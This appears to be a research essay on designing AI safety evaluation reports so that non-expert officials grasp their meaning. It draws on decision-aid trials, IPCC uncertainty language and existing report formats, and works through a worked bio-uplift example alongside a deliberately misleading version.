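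Another approach is to train people to find the gist for themselves. *Comparing two programs for helping patients make informed decisions about rheumatoid arthritis* (2020), published by PCORI, a US funder of medical research, reports a trial with 286 patients. All of them had access to a website about arthritis drugs, and half were also assigned to classes in gist reasoning. The main outcome was whether patients made an informed decision, which required answering at least 85% of the knowledge questions correctly and taking, or not taking, the drugs in line with their own attitudes.

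After six months, 49.4% of patients assigned to the classes met this standard, compared with 44.2% of the others. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 6.4 percentage points worse to 16.7 points better, so the trial can't rule out a useful benefit. Only 38.5% of patients assigned to the classes attended at least three of the four sessions, and the assigned group was more likely than the others to drop out of the study.

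In an unplanned analysis, the training seemed to help patients who had not met the standard at the start. After six months, 40.3% of these patients met it with the training and 23.6% without it. Patients who had already met it did somewhat worse with the training, though not significantly. Researchers who look at enough subgroups will usually find one that improved, so this result justifies little more than another trial.

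### How much carries over to officials

| Subject of the trial | Participants | What happened to the detail | Outcome | Effect of the gist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation links | Online workers | Kept, with gist added | Judgement that matches the tool's measures | Small improvement |
| Bowel cancer screening | Adults aged 45 to 59 | Kept, with gist added | Knowledge and intention | Slightly more knowledge |
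| Sexual risk | Teenagers | Kept, with gist added | Knowledge, attitudes and reported behaviour | Improvement on many outcomes |
| Ovarian cancer screening | Women aged 18 to 74 | Partly cut | Knowledge and intention | None found |
| Arthritis drugs | Patients | Kept, with training added | Informed decision | None found overall |

None of these trials tested officials or executives. The nearest evidence is Toma and Bell's experiment, in which decision aids made US officials more responsive to a programme's impact. Those aids supplied comparisons and arithmetic but did not explain what the numbers meant.

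The benefits all came from adding gist to the full detail, so they don't support removing numbers from evaluation reports. Words alone can mislead badly. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a review of research on medicine leaflets, describes a study of 120 patients taking statins. On average, patients estimated a side effect's frequency at 34.2% when a leaflet called it "common" and at 8.1% when it gave the numerical equivalent. For "rare", the estimates were 18.0% and 2.1%. A minister who reads only that a risk is "low" might misjudge it just as badly.

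Showing a threshold beside a number may not be enough for readers to understand it either. The review *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Laboratory Test Results* found that people could reliably spot a result outside the normal range. But the studies consistently showed that a number and a range were not enough on their own, and explanations of what a result meant improved understanding. An AI score printed next to an alert level has much the same format.

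Officials who understand a report better might still make the same decision, as participants did in the screening trial. Officials also have advisers who can explain a finding in person, so a written explanation could be less useful to them than to an online worker reading alone. The strongest result came from a 16-hour sex education course, and it may be the hardest to reproduce because officials rarely have that long to learn about a risk.

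In all five trials, the people who wrote the explanations were trying to inform readers or protect their health. An AI developer that explains its own results also has a product to sell. None of the trials tested whether readers would notice a wrong or slanted gist. Many might not, because someone who needs help to interpret a breakout score or a virology result would have trouble checking whether the help is right.

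## How far to design evaluation reports for readers who decide on the gist

The trials modestly support adding an explanation of what a result means while keeping the full detail. They don't show who should write the explanation, how certain it should sound or how a reader could check it.

### The case for stating the meaning

Broniatowski has made five recommendations to the US intelligence agencies, whose readers also have to act on technical findings outside their own field. Analysts should tell decision-makers what a finding means in context, because more detail without context only gives them more to misread. They should get that meaning from subject experts and, if the experts disagree, look for a broader interpretation that covers both views. They should tie each detail to the categorical statement it supports. Finally, the agencies should find, train and keep people with enough technical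 knowledge to translate a finding and enough familiarity with decision-makers to know what they care about.

Intelligence briefings already put the bottom line first, and the system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI do much the same. Broniatowski advises that the first line should also mean something to its reader, which a bare rating such as "Critical" may not.

Reyna similarly advises doctors to take a position on what the facts mean for the patient, explain why, and keep the facts available. For example, a drug that reduces pain by 30% might take it from 7 to 4.9 on a ten-point scale. The patient needs to know whether that makes unbearable pain bearable. Readers need the same kind of explanation for a safeguard that blocks 30% more attacks. The improvement matters a great deal if an attack that took an amateur an afternoon now takes an expert a month, but hardly at all if the amateur only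 has to try a few more times.

Reyna also opposes the common advice to present options equally as gains and as losses, because it leaves patients to reconcile two conflicting impressions. She thinks doctors should choose the interpretation that holds for most people most of the time and mention the main exceptions. This approach doesn't suit a developer's report on its own filter, because the developer has more to gain from the reader's choice than a doctor usually does. It seems safer to report both how many harmful requests the filter blocks and how many it lets through, and then explain what someone could do with the answers to the requests that get through.

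### What could go wrong

Fuzzy-trace theory predicts that stating a wrong finding simply can make it more persuasive. Broniatowski expects a coherent account to influence people whether or not it is accurate, and a flat claim to overwhelm a cautious ranking. The best reply is that a report can make doubt its main point, since "the experts disagree about whether this model is dangerous" is about as easy to remember as "this model is dangerous".

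Combining the experts' views can also lose information. In the dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes, the conclusion that both uses were plausible was less useful than the judgement that rockets were the more likely use. A statement of disagreement should therefore include how the experts rank the possibilities, if they do, and how many hold each view.

A developer that chooses the gist of its own test results has an interest in making it favorable. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, point out that companies in many industries have had strong incentives to game audits and influence how others report them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, give examples, including how Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests and how Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years. Reyna argues that explaining a finding does not change the reader's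 values. But she also holds that the gist affects which of those values come to mind, so whoever writes it has some influence over the decision.

Developers already choose a gist whenever they write an executive summary. If they have to state it openly and attach the evidence, outsiders can at least check it. Taking some of the choice away from developers would help more. The decision-maker or an outside body could set the rule for the verdict before the test, and an outside evaluator could write the gist, with a signed reply from the developer beside it. But an outside author isn't automatically independent, since Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its findings on Mythos 5.2.

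Readers also make different decisions, so no single gist will suit both a hospital buying a model and a regulator deciding whether to restrict it. Evaluators could name the few decisions a report is most likely to affect and write a statement for each. This takes more work, and separate summaries can diverge, as Anthropic's two descriptions of the CB-1 finding did. Linking every statement to the same table of results reduces that risk.

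Specialists need the details to check the claim. This objection should be the easiest to answer, because a report can state the meaning and keep the details, but the details are often missing. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a scoring method, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Such settings can matter a lot. For example, two organisations reported scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for Llama 3.2 on the same benchmark. A writer would need to know why the scores differ to give a trustworthy gist of either one.

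### Words, numbers and "a real possibility"

Evaluators often have to describe a probability that nobody has measured, as Anthropic did with the phrase "low rather than very low". The best evidence on how readers understand such phrases comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, defines "very likely" as a probability above 90% and "unlikely" as one below 33%.

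*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each conveyed. In every sample, their answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. The vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works.

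Some participants had only the panel's conversion table, while others saw the numbers in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The numbers raised the share of interpretations that matched the panel's scale from 27% to 40%, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, and roughly doubled it for the most extreme phrases. Most interpretations still didn't match, even though these readers had the right range in front of them. This fits Reyna's claim that people work from their own representation of a number they can see. One of the researchers suggested another explanation, that readers answered partly from their opinions about climate change.

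An institution can also change its definitions to match how its readers use words. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues set the range of probabilities for each phrase by how people ordinarily use it. About 40% of interpretations by Australian and British participants fell within these ranges, compared with 26% for the panel's own. Some of that gain is probably due to the width of the ranges, because the panel's ranges for the extreme phrases are narrow and a wider range includes more interpretations. Even so, an AI developer could learn something by asking officials what they take "low" to mean before using it.

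Phrases that convey similar probabilities can also give different impressions of the science. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 participants. People thought forecasts had less agreement among scientists and less evidence behind them when the forecasts used "unlikely" rather than an equivalent phrase such as "a small probability". If this carries over to AI, an official who reads that a model is "unlikely" to help someone make a weapon may suspect that the experts are divided, even if they all agree that the risk is small.

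Dissatisfaction with the phrase "serious possibility" started an influential movement in intelligence work to replace such phrases with numbers. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser found that numbers don't seem to make officials act rashly, but Reyna defends "serious possibility" and "real possibility" for cases where nobody knows the probability and the outcome is bad enough to prepare for. A patient facing surgery wants to know whether death is a real possibility or practically out of the question. Reyna argues that numbers need interpreting too, since a 25% chance of rain and a 25% chance of breast cancer are not the same level of risk.

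Budescu measures success by whether readers recover the intended probability, and Reyna by whether they understand what is at stake. Someone who takes "very likely" to mean 70% may still prepare sensibly for more heatwaves. But an official deciding whether to pay for an expensive safeguard may need to know whether "a real possibility" means one in ten or one in ten thousand, and the phrase could cover both.

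The evidence favours printing a phrase and a range together in evaluation reports whenever the evaluators have an estimate they can defend. If they don't have one, they should say so and choose a phrase from which readers can tell whether to prepare for the outcome. "Low rather than very low" is inadequate because it gives no range and no hint of what anyone should do differently.

### What existing formats give a non-expert

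Several groups have proposed better formats for AI evaluation results. Most of these formats give a non-expert more information about the quality of the evidence than about what the result means.

Evaluation Cards, released in June 2026, is an online tool that combines public test results for 5,816 models. Its research mode lists the exact settings missing from a result. The default summary mode, for regulators and other non-technical readers, describes the same gap in a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The summary mode also explains in plain language what each benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use. A minister could take away a useful gist about the evidence, such as "only one organisation has reported this score", which is true of 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in the collection.

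The minister can't learn from the tool whether the score is good enough. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out that judgment because it depends on the use and the jurisdiction. They don't give grades either, and they worry that developers will present complete documentation as proof of a good test. They interviewed 12 people while designing the tool (their abstract says 10), and every policy interviewee wanted clear takeaways. Two of them praised the result, but systematic user tests are planned and not yet done. The EvalEval Coalition's *How to use Evaluation Cards* has separate guides for policymakers, journalists and the public, so the summary mode may not be enough on its own.

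McCaslin and colleagues developed STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmark results, with advice from 23 experts. Under it, developers should state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong, and whether anyone disagreed significantly about the interpretation. An honest gist needs these facts, and the first two would answer Mowshowitz's complaint that outsiders can't tell which scores would have reversed a verdict. But STREAM covers only whether a report contains this information, not whether the interpretation is right, and it is best suited to specialists. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) uses it to compare reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

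Audit Cards cover the circumstances of a test, such as who ran it, what access they had and who paid them. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on each kind of information, using a scale of 0 to 2. The lowest average, 0.15, was for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Most reports lacked this information, and adding it would be a simple improvement because a non-expert can easily understand "the company paid for this test". The proposed card also includes an executive summary for non-technical readers, but the research behind it consisted of a literature review, an analysis of existing documents and interviews with 10 experts, with no test of whether readers made better decisions.

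In *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, Brooks, Huang and Mace propose a model card for policymakers. It would cover a model's purpose, data, performance, limitations, foreign competitors and effects on society, and each government agency would adapt it to its own needs. They replace Meta's description of Llama 3.1 as "an auto-regressive language model" with an explanation of how a model predicts text from relationships between words. The explanation is easier to read, but it doesn't help a minister decide anything, so in fuzzy-trace terms it still doesn't convey the gist. The section on effects on society comes closer, though a developer filling it in could easily choose a flattering gist. Brooks and colleagues report no test of the card on readers.

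Comparisons with people are often more helpful. The UK government's AI Security Institute describes cybersecurity tasks by the experience a person would need to do them. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed apprentice-level tasks (less than a year of experience) in 2023 and some expert-level tasks (typically more than ten years) in 2025. A minister can understand that ranking without knowing the benchmark, but may still wrongly assume that a model with one expert skill has an expert's other skills.

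Letter grades come closest to giving readers a verdict. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies' safety practices, and a reader learns within seconds that Anthropic came first with a C+. As usual with thresholds, the letters don't reflect the size of the differences between scores. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, and both got a C, although another 0.02 would have given OpenAI a C+. An overall grade also combines results from very different areas. Anthropic got a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for its plans to prevent existential risks, so a reader can fairly take away that it was the best of the nine, but not that it is safe.

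The index also hides disagreement, because the institute averages the grades of seven reviewers and keeps the individual grades confidential. Seven Cs average 2.0, but so do three As, a C and three Fs. A minister should react differently to those two panels, and publishing the spread of grades would take one extra line.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "AI nutrition label" for how models affect their users' wellbeing, with links from the summary to the underlying conversations. The links are useful for readers who want to check a claim. The validation described in the paper covers the test and its AI judge, but not whether readers understand the label.

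The closest thing to a test on decision-makers is a study of another format. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared a one-page card about an AI system's risks and benefits with a longer report containing much the same information. The 235 participants included 65 compliance experts, whose jobs resemble those of some real readers of evaluation reports. Each participant wrote one email using the card and another using the report, supporting or opposing a supermarket's use of face recognition at the checkout or of a licence plate reader in its car park.

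Two of the researchers rated the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used. Compliance experts averaged 3.59 with the card and 2.31 with the report, and they finished about two and a half minutes sooner with the card. Developers and members of the public also did better with the card. The difference is large and suggests that a well-organised page can help people who have to justify a recommendation.

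The study by Bogucka and colleagues doesn't show that participants reached better decisions. The systems were hypothetical and neither recommendation was wrong. The researchers gave high marks to emails that covered risks, mitigations, data and benefits. These are the card's main headings, so participants could do well by covering each heading in turn. Some found the card too simple for a complex decision. The researchers also didn't test what anyone remembered later. No published test of any of these formats appears to have included ministers or chief executives.

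### An uplift result, redesigned

Suppose a ministry must decide whether a developer may sell a model without its biology filter to any customer, or only to vetted laboratories. The ministry has said in advance that it will restrict sales if the model raises beginners' success at a key laboratory task by 10 percentage points or more. An evaluator runs an uplift trial using a harmless substitute for the dangerous work. In the usual style, the report might read:

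> The intervention arm outperformed the control arm by 9 percentage points (95% CI 1 to 17; p = 0.02), which is below the threshold of 10.

A minister could easily read this as "it's under the line, so it's fine". A version designed around gist would put the decision first and lead the reader from the meaning to the numbers:

> You are deciding whether to let the developer sell this model without its biology filter to anyone, or only to vetted laboratories. The model gives beginners real help with this kind of laboratory work, but we can't yet tell whether it gives enough to cross the line you set for restricting sales. Beginners with the model did better than beginners with only the internet, but much worse than trained technicians with only the internet. Beginners succeeded 24% of the time with the model (48 of 200) and 15% without it (30 of 200), while technicians succeeded 60% of the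 time (60 of 100). The model therefore added 9 percentage points, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 17 (95% confidence interval), and your line of 10 is inside that range. A trial more than six times as large would narrow the range to about 3 points either side. We would conclude that this model is under your line if the whole range were below 10, and over it if the whole range were above 10. A newer model, or a test of a different step in the work, would reopen the question.

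Each paragraph answers a question that the one before it raises. The minister learns that the model helps, then how much it helps compared with something familiar, then which figures support the comparison, and finally what could change the answer. A specialist can recalculate the interval from the counts. If the minister remembers only the second paragraph two weeks later, and remembers it as "it helps, but nobody knows if it helps enough", that is still a fair account of the trial.

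The evaluator has left the choice to the minister. One minister might restrict sales until the larger trial is finished, and another might allow them in the meantime, depending on how each weighs a possible catastrophe against useful research. The evaluator still had to choose which category to emphasise. The strict version of fuzzy-trace theory predicts that a statement ending at "real help" would lead the minister to restrict sales even if the model added only 2 points, so the second sentence refers to the ministry's own line.

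### The same layout, used to mislead

A developer that wanted to sell the model widely could use the same layout and the same trial:

> You are deciding whether researchers can use this model's full abilities in biology. The model did not reach your threshold for restricting sales. Beginners who used it were still far behind trained technicians, succeeding 24% of the time compared with 60%. The model raised beginners' success rate by 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1 to 17), which is below your threshold of 10. We would reconsider if a new trial found an increase clearly above 10 points.

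Every figure here is correct, and the interval is still included. But the developer has described the decision in terms of its benefits and treated an estimate just under the threshold as settling the question. The ranking leaves out the beginners who had only the internet, so the minister can't see where the increase of 9 points comes from. The last sentence also makes the conclusion very hard to overturn. If "clearly above" means that the whole interval must be above 10, and the model really adds 15 points, a second trial of the same size would meet that test only about one time in five.

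A campaigner could mislead in the other direction by writing that the model makes beginners "60% more likely to succeed", which is also true, because 24% is 1.6 times 15%. So the layout alone offers little protection. Three rules would prevent most of these tricks. The decision-maker should describe the decision in writing and set the line, the ranking should always include the group without the model, and the evaluator should publish, before the trial, which results would count as over, under or undecided.

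### A test with readers

The team writing a report could test fairly cheaply whether readers take the correct gist from a statement. It would first recruit perhaps five or six experts who had no part in writing the statement, including specialists in both biology and trial statistics. Each expert would read the full results and independently write down what the finding means for the decision. If the experts couldn't agree, there would be no single correct gist to test. The statement should then describe the disagreement, and the test should check whether readers notice it.

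The authors would then recruit officials with the same background as the intended readers and randomly give each the usual version or the redesigned one. Each official would first explain in their own words what the finding means, because a multiple-choice question would give away the possible answers. They would then choose an action, such as allowing sales, restricting them or waiting for the larger trial. Two people who didn't know which version each official had read would compare that official's explanation with the panel's.

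Actions are harder to mark, because experts in biology have no special authority over a minister's values. Giving everyone the same policy could solve this, for example "restrict sales unless the evidence shows that the model is under the line". Under that policy, an official who understands the trial should restrict sales, and one who allows them has probably taken "not reached" to mean "under".

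Some officials might just repeat the statement without understanding it. Describing a second trial with a plausible range of 2 to 6 points could check for this. Someone who understood the first result should see that the second puts the model under the line, although it also found "real help". Another group of officials could read the misleading version. If they are just as confident and mostly choose to allow sales, the layout makes a slanted gist more convincing without making it easier to detect.

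After two weeks, the same officials would again state the meaning and the action, without seeing the report. They would also identify which of several sentences had appeared in it. Some of these would be false but plausible, such as "the model makes beginners as capable as technicians". According to fuzzy-trace theory, officials who read the redesigned version should forget most of the figures but remember the meaning and the decision. If their advantage disappeared within two weeks, the redesign would be of little use to a minister who decides after a delay.

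A developer would need about 58 officials in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct explanations from 50% to 75%. That means inviting roughly 900 people if they respond at the 13% rate in Toma and Bell's experiment. Few developers will do that for every finding. They could instead show a draft to eight or ten officials and revise it until most of them get the meaning right, as Smith and colleagues did with their screening leaflet, and run the full trial only for a standard layout that many reports will use.
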